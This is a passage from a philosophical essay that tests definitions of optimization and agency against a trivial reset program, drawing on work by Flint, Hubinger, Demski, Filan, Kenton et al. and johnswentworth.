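For a person without a calculator, this test sorts the cases much as intuition does. The reset and the clamp have no intermediate steps, and the halving rule's steps are easy to predict. The square-root program's intermediate estimates are tedious to work out, but we can easily predict that it will end at the root. The robot arm's motions are harder still to predict, though we can be fairly sure that the ball will reach the bottom. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" is hardly simpler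 than "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees". This may be why people disagree about it.

So we have a principled reason to set the reset apart, but it depends on the observer as much as on the system. Yudkowsky calls the criterion epistemic and says that a sufficiently powerful mind could treat a human brain as a set of moving parts. A computer can predict every step of the square-root program by running it. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter found it odd that learning how an algorithm works should make its output less optimized. Another replied that the knowledge only makes the result less surprising. The first answered that someone who knew everything would then find no optimizers anywhere. That would be a serious drawback for Flint, who wanted to say what makes a physical process count as optimization.

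Yudkowsky also distinguishes optimization power from impressiveness. When people see an obvious program that produces many solutions, they find the solutions together no more impressive than writing the program. To its programmers, the chess computer Deep Blue was a single achievement, even though it had to work out good moves anew in every game. This distinction explains the reaction to Gleave's example quite well. Widening the variable raises the bits of optimization but doesn't make `x = 0` any harder to write, so we are no more impressed.

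A defender of the definition can use this distinction to argue that people who deny that the reset optimizes are mistaking its unimpressiveness for a lack of optimization power. I find this more convincing than calling the reset weak, because neither the bits formula nor most of the proposed repairs support that description. But the defender has to accept that a loop clearing a gigabyte is a more powerful optimizer than any program that has ever planned a route. Dovetail can accept this, since it looks for the interesting cases among agents rather than at the top of a scale of power. Flint would have more trouble, because he uses his scale of degrees to explain how a robot moving a ball differs from a ball rolling on its own.

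## Requiring an internal search

A critic can grant that the reset converges but object to how it does so. On this view, a system optimizes only if it searches internally, by generating candidates, evaluating them against a criterion and selecting among them. The line `x = 0` does none of this. The search requirement can either supplement convergence in a definition of optimization or replace it.

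### Definitions that look inside the system

In 2019 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and his co-authors defined "optimizer" in order to describe trained machine learning models that do optimization of their own. Under their definition, which Demski (2019) quotes in *Selection vs Control*, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements, such as outputs, plans or strategies, that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. They add that this depends on the algorithm the system physically implements, so a system is not an optimizer just because its behaviour happens to maximize something. They say that a bottle cap, for example, is not an optimizer, although someone has optimized it to keep water in.

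The bottle cap example comes from an essay by Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions that compare the world with a system to the world without it. His other example was his liver. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine anything it could do that would make him much richer than he is. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm, ideally so that one could tell whether a program optimizes by reading its source code, without running it. In a later review of the essay, he said his underlying view was that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", and that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he was asking for.

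Richard Ngo came to a similar view by thinking about perturbations. In his exchange with Flint, he pointed out that flicking a switch, a tiny physical change, can turn off a powerful optimizing system. To treat the flick as a large perturbation, one must already know which part of the system does the optimizing. Ngo therefore preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs rather than by its outcomes. As a first attempt, he suggested that an agent is an optimizer if it does "planning via abstraction towards some goal". He acknowledged that this excludes evolution and said the definition probably needed broadening.

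A system can meet a requirement for internal search without converging on anything outside itself. Suppose Flint's robot compares many routes on a map of the valley and follows the best one, but the map is so bad that the ball ends up somewhere different each time. The robot searches, but the system does not tend to bring the ball to the bottom. In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, one reader suggested that everything with an internal search is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another objected that a search takes place within a model, which may not match the world. The first replied that the program's own variables still converge. This is true of many searches, but it shifts the discussion from the valley to the computer.

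### Trying out options and steering

Demski thinks people use "optimization" for two different things, which he calls selection and control. A selection process can try any option and gets feedback on each one it tries. Trying one option does not make another better or worse, and only the final choice matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly constructs a possible solution and checks how good it is.

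His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it flies only one path, and each adjustment affects where it can go next. *Control vs Selection*, a later post, contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport you to any point in space and back, so you can look everywhere for the target before choosing a place.

The difference between selection and control affects any attempt to measure optimization. A selection process contains its options and their scores, so an observer can compare its output with an option picked at random. For a missile, the alternatives are flights that never took place, and the observer has to decide which of them to count. In these terms, Flint's definition treats every system as a controller, because it depends only on where the system goes from various starting points. Hubinger et al.'s definition counts only selection.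 Demski does not want to restrict the word "optimization" to either selection or control.

Many systems combine the two. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by examining and scoring many possibilities. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make a powerful one, but it is not the only way. A guided missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula instead of searching for one. Such a missile would represent its objective and reason about how to achieve it, yet the search-based definition would exclude it. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they start to search.

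One of Hubinger's co-authors replied to Demski with a reason for concentrating on selection. Given a very unfamiliar input, a system that selects will still output something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and would have preferred a distinction based purely on behaviour, because behaviour is what causes harm, but the group had not found one.

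### Applying the condition to the test cases

| Case | Candidates | Use of an objective | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | None | None | No |
| Clamp | x and the ends of the interval, two at a time | Compares sizes | Arguable |
| Halving rule | None | None | No |
| Gradient descent for the square root of two | One estimate at a time | Uses the slope, ignores the value | Doubtful |
| Thermostat | None | Compares the room with the set temperature | No |
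| Robot and ball | Routes, if the robot plans | Depends on its program | Depends on its program |

Requiring an internal search admits value iteration, which scores actions and keeps the best, and excludes a loop that multiplies x by 0.9. The contraction condition failed to separate the two.

The clamp, whose code is `min(max(x, 0), 10)`, is hard to classify. When x is 37, `max` compares 37 with 0 and selects 37, then `min` compares 37 with 10 and selects 10. Each step compares two candidates by a criterion and selects one. If this counts as a search, the clamp optimizes and the reset does not, which is not the division the critic wanted. The critic could reply that the criterion must be the quantity that the whole system minimizes. The clamp minimizes the distance from x to the interval from 0 to 10, but its code never calculates that distance.

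But the same reply would exclude Flint's square-root program. His code calculates the objective, (x² − 2)², on every pass but never uses the result. Only the slope affects the next estimate, so deleting the line that calculates the objective would not change any estimate. The program also never compares two estimates or rejects one. Starting from 30, it accepts −77.76, where the objective is about 45 times as high.

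A small change turns it into a search. On each pass, the program tries the usual step, calculates the objective at the new point, and halves the step until the objective is lower than before. From 30, this version rejects −77.76 and accepts −23.88. On the next pass it rejects 30.4 and accepts 3.26, and from there it descends to the square root of two. Evaluating candidates therefore helps from this starting point. From Flint's own starting value of 1, however, the usual step always lowers the objective. The two versions then produce exactly the same estimates, yet on a strict reading of the condition only the version that searches is optimizing.

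Demski reads it more generously. He regards gradient descent as selection, and says that a local search, which considers only small changes to its latest option, has merely limited itself to a shorter list. This keeps Flint's program but makes it hard to exclude the halving rule, which is gradient descent on x² with a step size of 1/4. A programmer could write it as

```
x = x - 0.25 * (2*x)
```

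where 2x is the slope. It now has the same working parts as the square-root program without its exit test, namely an estimate, a slope and a step size. If only this version counts as a search, then whether halving a number is optimization depends on whether anyone has simplified the arithmetic.

The thermostat meets half of the definition. Real thermostats explicitly represent the target temperature, as Demski notes, but they don't work out what would happen with the heating on or off. A more complex thermostat could simulate the next ten minutes under each option and choose the one that brought the room closer to 20 degrees. In an ordinary room, it might switch the heating at nearly the same times as a simple thermostat. People who disagree about whether a thermostat pursues anything would have to decide whether their disagreement was about this kind of simulation.

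Flint's tree fails too, although it was one of the main cases that he wanted his definition to cover.

### A solver that uses algebra

Shortly after Flint published his essay, a commenter objected that his definition requires time to pass. There must be a starting state and a later state for the system to move between. But one could write a program that takes a convex objective function, differentiates it symbolically, and solves for the point where the slope is zero. For an objective of the form ax² + bx + c, with a above 0, the slope is 2ax + b, so the program is a single line:

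```
x = -b / (2*a)
```

Given 3x² − 12x + 5, the algorithm outputs 2, the value of x at the minimum. It doesn't start with a guess and improve it step by step. The commenter asked whether there was any argument that it isn't an optimizer.

Flint conceded quite a lot. He agreed that methods like this are optimization by any normal use of the term, and that his definition departs from normal use here. He did add that they are rarer in practice than one might think. Even the formula for a quadratic equation needs a square root, which computers usually find by iteration. (He also said that people usually avoid Gaussian elimination, the method of solving linear equations by removing one unknown at a time, because it is too unstable. This is an exaggeration, since standard numerical libraries use a version of it by default.)

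Flint's main reply was that such methods do not correct errors. If someone flips a bit halfway through a Gaussian elimination, the mistake carries through to the answer, while an iterative method shrinks such an error towards zero. Flint was interested in processes that keep moving the world towards a target despite disturbance, because he thought they were central to agency. He allowed that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them.

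This reply supports studying convergence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to replace convergence with search, because the algebraic solver doesn't search either. The solver examines no candidates and compares no scores. The search condition does include the commenter's other example, a machine that tests many options in parallel and outputs the best. The condition therefore covers optimization that happens all at once only when it involves testing options.

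The solver is also uncomfortably similar to the reset. Given the objective x² (a = 1, b = 0), it sets x to 0. When newstorkcity argued that such a solver meets Flint's definition if it is run in a loop, someone pointed out in reply that the argument would apply to any deterministic program with an output. The solver is surely an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and a definition ought to identify that sense, but looking for a search will not do so. The solver is distinctive because its output is the minimum for every a and b it might be given, which is a fact about how its output varies with its input.

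### Two programs with the same effect

The hardest case for the search condition is a pair of programs that differ only in whether they search. Each program below is the body of an endless loop.

```
assign:   x = 0

search:   best = -2147483648
          for c in all 32-bit integers:
              if c*c < best*best:  best = c
          x = best
```

The second program examines all 4,294,967,296 integers that fit in 32 bits and assigns x the one with the smallest square, which is always 0. Both programs set x to 0 and restore that value after someone changes it, although the second may take several seconds. Under the definition by Hubinger and his co-authors, only the second is an optimizer.

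A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, may substitute faster instructions as long as the results stay the same. Some compilers already replace a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n with a formula for the total. In principle, a compiler could use the facts that squares are never negative and that 0 squared is 0 to turn the second program into the first. This raises the question of whether compiling the program removed the optimization.

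#### The structuralist's answer

Someone who defines optimization by internal structure can say that the compiled program, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimization that took place earlier, in the compiler or in the programmer's head. This works well if the compiler reached its result by running the loop, because the four billion comparisons then took place once and the compiled program stores the outcome. Machine learning researchers call a similar arrangement amortized optimization, in which a system evaluates a function fixed in advance instead of working out the best response each time.

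This argument works less well if the compiler used algebra. In that case, nobody compared the squares of four billion integers, not even the person who gave the compiler its rule. A structuralist might point out that compilers also search, by trying different versions of a program and keeping a fast one. But that search is for speed, while the search missing from the compiled program was for a small square. Moreover, a programmer who types `x = 0` to clear a counter, without thinking about squares, can end up with identical machine code, so nobody can tell from the compiled program which history it had.

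Timing raises a further difficulty. If someone changes x to a million an hour after compilation, the loop returns it to 0. Events at compile time explain why the program contains the number 0, but not why x returns to it. A structuralist can answer that optimization means finding the target, not keeping a variable there. This answer is consistent, but it leaves out the phenomenon Flint set out to describe. It also makes the search program an odd optimizer, since every pass after the first finds what the program has already found.

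#### The behaviourist's answer

A behaviourist says that nothing vanished, because the two programs had the same effect on x all along. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* supports this side by arguing that people who ask whether a system is goal-directed care about the range of things it might do, and that even a purely structural definition would matter because of how it limits that range. In a related exchange, one researcher compared goal-directedness to anger. If you knew everything a person would do in every situation, knowing whether they were really angry or only pretending would not change your predictions, so looking inside would only be a practical shortcut for predicting behaviour. Another researcher disagreed, arguing that two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one is tired, and anger is still a real feature of both.

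The behaviourist has to decide what counts as behaviour. The two programs are equivalent only to an observer who watches only x. The search program takes longer and produces more heat than the reset, and it can fail in a way the reset can't. If someone changes `best` to 7 after the loop has passed 7, the program writes 7 into x at the end of the pass, and the error remains until the end of the next one. Flint includes the whole computer in his systems, so on his terms the two programs behave differently, and the reset is more robust.

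Either verdict is awkward, even for that observer. If both programs optimize, then the reset optimizes, which the critic wanted to deny. If neither does, the behaviourist has to explain why an exhaustive search is not optimization, and the explanation will apply beyond this example. A program that finds the shortest tour of ten particular cities always outputs the same tour, or one of equal length, so a compiler could replace it with a line that assigns the tour. A behaviourist who watches a program solve one fixed problem therefore cannot distinguish any optimization algorithm from a stored answer.

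Structure can still matter when the outputs are the same. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares a behavioural account, which uses a goal to predict what a system will do, with a mechanistic account, which concerns how the system represents and uses the goal. The post draws an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any path through them succeeds. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic counterpart that follows a single path and accepts exactly the same strings.

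The two can differ greatly in size, however. To check whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string of 0s and 1s is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024. Similarly, a table of stored answers can match a search on every input, but the table grows with the number of inputs. Engineers have good reason to care about this difference, but it doesn't justify reserving the word "optimization" for the smaller machine. In the reset example, the program without the search is also the smaller one.

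### Defining search without mentioning optimization

The condition would be circular if the only way to explain "search" were to call it what optimizers do. Some of the usual wording comes close to this. Hubinger and his co-authors describe a system "looking for" elements with high scores, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described such a model as "itself trying to do some search". Looking and trying imply a purpose, as does Ngo's "planning" towards "some goal". A critic who rejects the reset as an optimizer because it pursues nothing therefore cannot use these terms to explain pursuit.

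A more mechanical version avoids them. It counts a process as searching if the process represents several candidates, calculates a score for each, and outputs the candidate with the best score. This describes the search program exactly without mentioning goals or trying. It refers to the best score, so it defines search as one way of solving an optimization problem in the computer scientist's sense. The definition is not circular, because the mathematical notion of an optimization problem does not depend on any view about physical systems.

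But it is unclear why searching should be treated differently from other ways of solving the problem. If a system has to compare candidates to count as an optimizer, the definition excludes the algebraic solver, which finds the same minimum with less work. The definition could accept any method instead, but then it would include the reset, which minimizes x² by having the answer in its code.

The mechanical version must also exclude programs that calculate scores but don't use them. For example, a program could calculate all four billion squares, discard them and assign 0. It would evaluate every candidate as a search does, but the results would go unused, much like the objective that Flint's code calculates. To exclude such a program, the definition must require the output to depend on the scores, so that different scores would have led to a different output. Because this requirement concerns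 how the program would respond to a change, the structural definition still relies on a kind of behaviour, that of the system's inner parts.

Demski tried several ways of making his distinction precise. He first considered the quality of feedback. If checking an option takes no resources, a process can check them all and output the best, and if checking is impossible, it has to commit to one attempt. But a thermostat with a perfect sensor is still a controller, and a chess program still searches even though it can only estimate a move's value. He then considered whether early choices affect later ones. This criterion fails for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The machines stay the same whatever the gambler does, but every pull wins or loses real money, so Demski counts it as control.

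Demski's best candidate for separating selection from control was whether only the final result matters or every result along the way does. Evolution by natural selection is a counterexample, because he considers it obviously a selection process, yet it has no final output. One commenter doubted that evolution belongs with selection, since it can only modify existing organisms, and earlier organisms form part of the environment that tests later ones. Another exchange under the post was about whether the fast Fourier transform, a sophisticated method for breaking a signal into frequencies, involves search, and how to define "search" to settle this. Demski describes selection and control as clusters of cases, but he also suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system, in which case whether a system searches would depend partly on the analyst.

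Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine tests of behaviour and tests that look for goals in a system's internal states. They find technical and conceptual problems with both and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It can indeed be unclear what counts as a candidate or a score in a physical system without labelled parts, but the pair of programs is a more favourable case for the structuralist. Once we have agreed to ask whether a processor squares four billion integers and compares the results, the answer does not depend on the observer.

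Filan made a similar point in reply to a reader who claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who do not understand how a thing works. He said that even if he understood a system implementing the UCB algorithm down to the physical level, it would still seem to him to be optimizing. UCB is a method for the gambler's problem. It scores each slot machine by adding a bonus for having had few tries to its average winnings so far, then plays the machine with the highest score. Knowing this makes every choice predictable, but the algorithm still scores the machines and chooses among them. The search condition therefore has an advantage over Yudkowsky's test, whose result depends on how much the observer can predict. Unlike Flint's square-root program, however, UCB is an easy case for the condition because it compares explicit scores for a list of options.

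## Requiring more varied behaviour

Besides changing x and waiting for it to return, an observer who cannot look inside a program can alter the program slightly, block its path, give it a different problem or change what its actions do. Each of these experiments suggests a condition that a trivial program might not meet even though it converges.

Requiring more reliable convergence doesn't exclude trivial cases. *Robust Constraint*, an undated work in progress, calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" because it admits a ball rolling downhill. It proposes taking every state that a set of constraints allows, running each for t steps, and scoring the results. If the worst result scores at least p, the constraints "robustly constrain" the system. Suppose the constraints say only that the ball is somewhere in the valley, and that the bottom scores 1 and everywhere else 0. After enough time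 every allowed state scores 1, so the ball passes. The reset also passes, after one iteration of its loop. The proposal is therefore as lenient as Flint's, although it avoids the word "optimization" and so implies nothing about purpose. The draft also sketches a second level of constraints that would act on the first, but does not develop it.

### Changing the target and separating the parts

Flint's two other grades, retargetability and duality, look more promising because he uses them to distinguish robots from balls. In *The ground of optimization*, a robot that moves a vase does well on both, because changing a few memory registers would make it take the vase somewhere else, and the robot is plainly distinct from the vase. A tree's retargetability is intermediate, because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

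The reset can be given a new target just as the robot can. Changing `x = 0` to `x = 7` makes 7 the target, and the reset recovers from disturbances exactly as before. Flipping a single bit of the stored constant can change the target from 0 to 1, 2 or 4. The clamp's interval is just as easy to move, and a thermostat has a dial for setting its target temperature. In Flint's square-root program, flipping one bit changes the 2 in the slope formula to a 3, and the program then finds the square root of three.

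The halving rule, by contrast, can't be given a new target by changing its only constant, the 2 in x/2. Dividing by 3 still leads to 0, dividing by 1 leaves x unchanged, and dividing by 0.5 makes x grow without limit. To make the rule converge to 7, a programmer has to add a term, as in x/2 + 3.5. So a definition that required retargetability would exclude the halving rule and the ball but keep the reset, which can have any value of x as its target.

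Duality does not help either. Flint expects a highly dualistic system to withstand changes to its object but break easily when someone interferes with its engine. The reset fits this description. Its code is separate from its variable, and it restores x after any change, but one wrong bit in the code can stop it. Both grades therefore place it with the robot and above the ball.

Flint does not offer either grade as a condition for optimization. He suggests that retargetability may point towards something like agency, because someone who can change a system's target can make it match their own goals. But few people who deny that the reset is an optimizer would accept it as an agent. Whoever retargets the reset must already know where x should end up, whereas someone who changes the 2 to a 3 in the square-root program can leave the program to find 1.732.

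### Getting round obstacles

A perturbation can change the route to the target as well as the system's state. The psychologist William James contrasted magnets, which never go around a piece of wood between them, with Romeo, who finds another way to reach Juliet. Flint's robot is like Romeo because it lifts the ball over a barrier.

We can put a barrier in front of the programs too. Suppose the memory that holds x cannot store a number between 4 and 5 and keeps the old value instead. Starting from 37, the halving rule reaches 18.5 and then 9.25, where it stays because the next value would be 4.625. The square-root program, started at 10, reaches 6.08 and then 5.23, and stops there because its next value would be 4.70. The reset goes directly from 37 to 0. The clamp jumps a similar gap just above 10. This test favours the reset over gradient descent because the reset takes longer steps.

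Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied obstacles in three almost as familiar methods for putting numbers in order, called bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort. Normally one central program moves all the numbers. The researchers also wrote versions in which each number is a "cell" that runs its own copy of a rule. In bubble sort, for instance, a cell swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In selection sort, a cell can swap with a distant cell.

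The researchers then froze one, two or three cells. Some frozen cells could not start a swap but could be moved by others, while the rest could not move at all. An error is a number smaller than the one to its left. The averages below come from 100 runs of the cell-based versions.

| Sorting method | Type of frozen cell | Errors with 1 frozen | With 2 frozen | With 3 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
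| Bubble sort | Movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection sort | Movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble sort | Immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection sort | Immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

All the cell-based versions made fewer errors than the centrally controlled ones. Zhang and colleagues were more interested in what they call delayed gratification, in which the list becomes less sorted for a while and then improves. Their score for it is the amount by which the later gain exceeds the earlier loss, divided by the loss. Because even a random walk sometimes moves away from its goal, they checked whether the score depended on the number of frozen cells. For bubble sort it rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and for selection sort there was no clear trend. The rules contain no step that checks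 whether a move worked, so the researchers regard delayed gratification as problem-solving that nobody programmed.

The results support a more modest interpretation, because bubble sort's apparent backward steps depend on how one measures progress. Consider the list 2, 4, 1, 3, in which three of the four numbers are in order by the study's measure (the first always counts). Swapping 4 and 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, in which only two are in order, but the swap also reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from three to two. Every swap in bubble sort removes exactly one such pair, with or without frozen cells, so by this second measure the list never moves away from sorted order.

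Bubble sort does not get round an immovable cell either. Its cells swap only with their neighbours, so it sorts the numbers on each side of the frozen cell separately. The frozen cell's number is then usually smaller than the one on its left and larger than the one on its right, which makes two errors. For 100 different numbers with one, two or three frozen cells in random places, this predicts averages of about 1.90, 3.67 and 5.35 errors, very close to the reported 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. Selection sort does get numbers past a frozen cell, because its cells can swap across it, but it is also the method that showed no clear trend in delayed gratification.

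Published criticism has focused on another result, that cells following the same rule tended to cluster when the researchers mixed cells with different rules. With bubble sort and selection sort, the share of cells next to one of their own kind peaked at 0.72, against 0.65 in a control where both kinds followed the same rule. In *Ep 259* of his podcast *ToKCast*, Hall (2026) disputed how surprising such findings are. According to a short forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, Hall argues that once each number acts on a local rule, one is no longer studying the original algorithm, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The post is second-hand, but its point about method is fair and applies equally to the comparison of error rates.

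The dispute matters less to the definition of optimization than it might seem. If Zhang and colleagues are right that a rule that only compares two numbers can get around obstacles, then the condition admits very simple programs, and if the critics are right, passing the test shows little.

One could require a system to try another method when its usual one fails. But a programmer could meet this requirement by adding a spare circuit to the reset:

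```
x = 0
if x != 0:  write 0 to x through the spare circuit
```

This program reaches the same end in different ways, but it seems as trivial as before. Flint already counts barriers as perturbations, so the condition amounts to requiring more of the robustness that his definition includes.

### Succeeding in unfamiliar environments

The review posted under *The ground of optimization* that called the perturbation clause redundant also says that Flint's account lacks learning. The review equates agency with optimization plus learning. An optimizing system steers one particular world towards an outcome, whereas an agent can do so in any of a class of worlds, without knowing in advance which one it is in.

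The solver that finds the minimum of ax² + bx + c behaves like the reset on x², but only the solver gives the right answer when the minimum moves. Requiring an algorithm to succeed across many problems therefore distinguishes the two, which the search condition did not.

The solver still has to be told a and b, so it doesn't meet the requirement of not knowing in advance which problem it faces. A program that can only evaluate the objective at points of its choice could work them out. If the objective is 3x² − 12x + 5, for instance, its values at −1, 0 and 1 are 20, 5 and −4. The value at 0 gives c = 5, and the other two give a = (20 − 4)/2 − 5 = 3 and b = (−4 − 20)/2 = −12. The program can then calculate that the minimum is at x = 2. It has identified the problem it faces using only arithmetic.

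Flint's square-root program fails this condition because it has a single objective written into its code. A general gradient descent routine, which accepts any objective, would do better. A thermostat copes with rooms of different sizes and unexpected draughts, but it doesn't learn about them. The robot passes only if it can cope with valleys that nobody prepared it for.

The verdict then depends on which environments count. In a discussion of Filan's bottle cap, one commenter imagined a superintelligent cap that had its own manufacturing arms and was dedicated to staying on the bottle. It would succeed in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including ones where people tried to remove it. Another commenter asked how to count and weight the circumstances, since boulders outperform people at many tasks under realistic conditions. Similarly, a critic of the reset would test it on problems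 with different minima, but a defender could test it on a million computers with different hardware on which x has to be 0.

The review cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of the same idea. Their definition averages a system's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. This prevents anyone from choosing a convenient list of environments, though the weights still depend on the language used to describe them.

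The reviewer offers breadth as part of a definition of agency and does not propose to stop calling simpler systems optimizers. The reviewer wants the narrower category because studying the risks of optimization in general would mean including pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although these problems need very different solutions. Flint places optimizing systems between AI services in general and goal-directed agents. His example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree, but the reviewer objects that a tree is not an AI system and asks for an example that is.

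### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To apply this definition, one changes the link between an action and its result and checks whether the system acts differently. Moving x is not enough, because it does not change that link.

Suppose a fault makes the computer add 5 to every number before storing it in x. The reset still writes 0, so x stays at 5. A system that adapted would write −5. The halving rule now replaces x with x/2 + 5 and converges to 10. The clamp ends outside its interval, at 15. The square-root program, from its usual start at 1, settles near 10.8, far from the root. Each program responds to the new value of x, but none changes its rule to allow for the fault.

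A thermostat fails in the same way if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, because it then turns the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues use this example to show that whether something counts as an agent depends on what one includes in the system. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that it would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

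By the same reasoning, the reset and its programmer together count as an agent, because a programmer who knew about the fault would have written `x = -5`. That may be right for the pair, but a critic has to exclude the programmer before using the condition against the reset. The robot meets the condition even without counting its designers if it can discover that someone has swapped the wires to its motors and then adjust its movements.

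Adaptation is the cleanest of these behavioural tests for excluding the reset, because one experiment is enough and there is no need to count environments. But it also excludes Flint's gradient descent example and an ordinary thermostat. It defines agency, as Kenton and colleagues intended, and leaves open what to call systems that converge without adapting.

### Having effects far away

All four programs change only a number in their own computer's memory, while the robot moves a ball some distance away. In *Optimization at a Distance*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that this kind of difference matters for agents. Anyone can draw a boundary round a rock and claim that it "wants" to do whatever it does. To avoid this problem, he considers only systems that optimize something far from themselves.

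He represents the world as a network in which arrows run from causes to effects. Two parts are far apart if many layers lie between them, so they can be distant in time as well as in space. Someone planning a party, for example, is far from the party. According to a result he calls the Telephone Theorem, distant parts affect each other only through information that survives all the layers between them, usually a small summary of what happened at the source. He defines an agent's actions as the contents of this summary. Air molecules bouncing off a person's hair are not actions, because almost nothing about the individual collisions survives at a distance.

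One objection is that any goal about a distant outcome can be translated into a preference over nearby actions. If an action leads to a better party, one can say that the agent prefers that action. johnswentworth accepts this but replies that a preference over nearby actions may not translate back into any goal about distant things. He adds that he has not yet shown that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.

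The reset can pass or fail the condition, depending on what the computer is connected to. If nothing reads x, the program has almost no effect beyond the machine, so it fails. Gradient descent on an isolated computer fails for the same reason. But suppose x controls a valve at the far end of a pipeline, which is open when x is odd and closed when x is even. The same program then keeps the valve closed even if someone keeps changing x, so it passes.

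The condition is easier to meet if distance in time counts. One commenter pointed out that bacteria follow chemicals in their immediate surroundings. johnswentworth answered that most agent-like things that persist are optimizing their own future state, which is far away in time. But a reset that runs for a year also determines what x will be at the end of the year. Another commenter thought that a rock might be optimizing for remaining a rock. To exclude rocks, johnswentworth also requires that the optimization be robust to changes in the environment, though his post doesn't develop this condition. The reset is robust to any change to x, so it would still meet both conditions.

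Distance is more useful for measuring optimization. A sequel proves that a system cannot apply more bits of optimization to a distant target than to its direct outputs. If a 64-bit variable would otherwise hold a random number, the reset applies 64 bits of optimization to the variable but only 1 bit to the valve, which would have been closed half the time anyway. Widening the variable does not raise the valve's score, which partly answers Gleave's complaint. But with 64 valves, each controlled by its own bit, the score is 64 again.

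johnswentworth is frank about what the condition is for. Asked about an agent that cares only about things close to itself, he replied that he probably doesn't care about that agent, because it will stay in its corner of the universe. So a system that fails the condition may still be optimizing, in a way that rarely matters to anyone else.

### Comparing lengths of description

A reset's target is written in its code, so another possible test is to require a program to achieve more bits of optimization than its own length in bits. The program would then have to do more than carry out a choice the programmer had already spelled out.

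This requirement excludes a reset to a fixed number chosen by 64 coin tosses. The reset achieves 64 bits, but its program must contain the number, which can almost never be shortened, and the instructions for storing it and repeating the loop. A straightforward version takes 12 bytes, or 96 bits, in the machine code of most desktop computers.

A reset to zero is much shorter. In the same machine code, a loop that clears a 64-bit variable takes four bytes, or 32 bits, and achieves 64 bits of optimization, twice its length. A loop that repeatedly halves an unsigned 64-bit integer takes five bytes, or 40 bits, and also passes. Clearing more memory requires a slightly longer program, because the code must specify how much to clear, but the length grows far more slowly than the score. A program of a few dozen bytes can clear a gigabyte and achieve 8 billion bits. The requirement therefore admits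 the example that Gleave raised, and the example passes by a larger margin as the variable gets wider.

It also excludes systems that the critic wants to keep. Flint's square-root program achieves about 35 bits, but its text has more than 200 characters, or over 1,600 bits in a standard encoding. Even its central step, shortened to `x-=.004*x*(x*x-2)`, takes 136 bits. The robot scores about 13 bits in a single valley, and its software is certainly longer than that. Adding up the robot's scores over many valleys and targets might give a total that exceeds the length of its software, but it would bring back the question of which environments to count.

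*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same system, one as a device that turns inputs into outputs by a rule and the other as an agent that acts to achieve a goal. An observer gives each description a prior probability, higher for simpler ones, and updates it according to how well the description predicts what the system does. If two descriptions predict the behaviour equally well and one is ten bits shorter, a prior that halves with each extra bit makes the shorter one 1,024 times as probable.

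The reset is then a device, because "it writes 0" predicts everything it does and a goal such as "keep x at 0" adds no further predictions. "It halves x" describes the halving rule equally well, and the clamp's rule is short too. The robot, however, may make thousands of different movements in response to different barriers, and "it gets the ball to the bottom by the easiest route" could predict most of them in far fewer words than a list would take.

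The square-root program is also a device. Its short update rule predicts every estimate exactly. The goal of minimizing (x² − 2)² predicts the final estimate, but it doesn't explain why a system with that goal would take 1,300 small steps to get there. Under Yudkowsky's test, by contrast, describing a system by its goal can be useful to someone who only wants to know the result.

The contrast between the robot's mechanical and goal-based descriptions also weakens if any program can serve as the mechanical one, because an observer can then use the robot's own planning software. That software already contains the goal, so the mechanical description need not be much longer than the goal-based one. Keeping the contrast requires restricting mechanical descriptions, for instance to rules that an observer can calculate quickly. The answer then depends on the restriction as well as on the observer's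 prior. The paper's subtitle accordingly calls its definition relative, and the paper defines agency rather than optimization.

The table below applies each of these conditions to the test cases. No condition excludes the reset, the clamp and the halving rule while keeping gradient descent, the thermostat and the robot.

| Condition | Reset | Clamp | Halving rule | Gradient descent for the square root of two | Thermostat | Robot and ball |
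|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small change gives it a new target | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its engine is distinct from its object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
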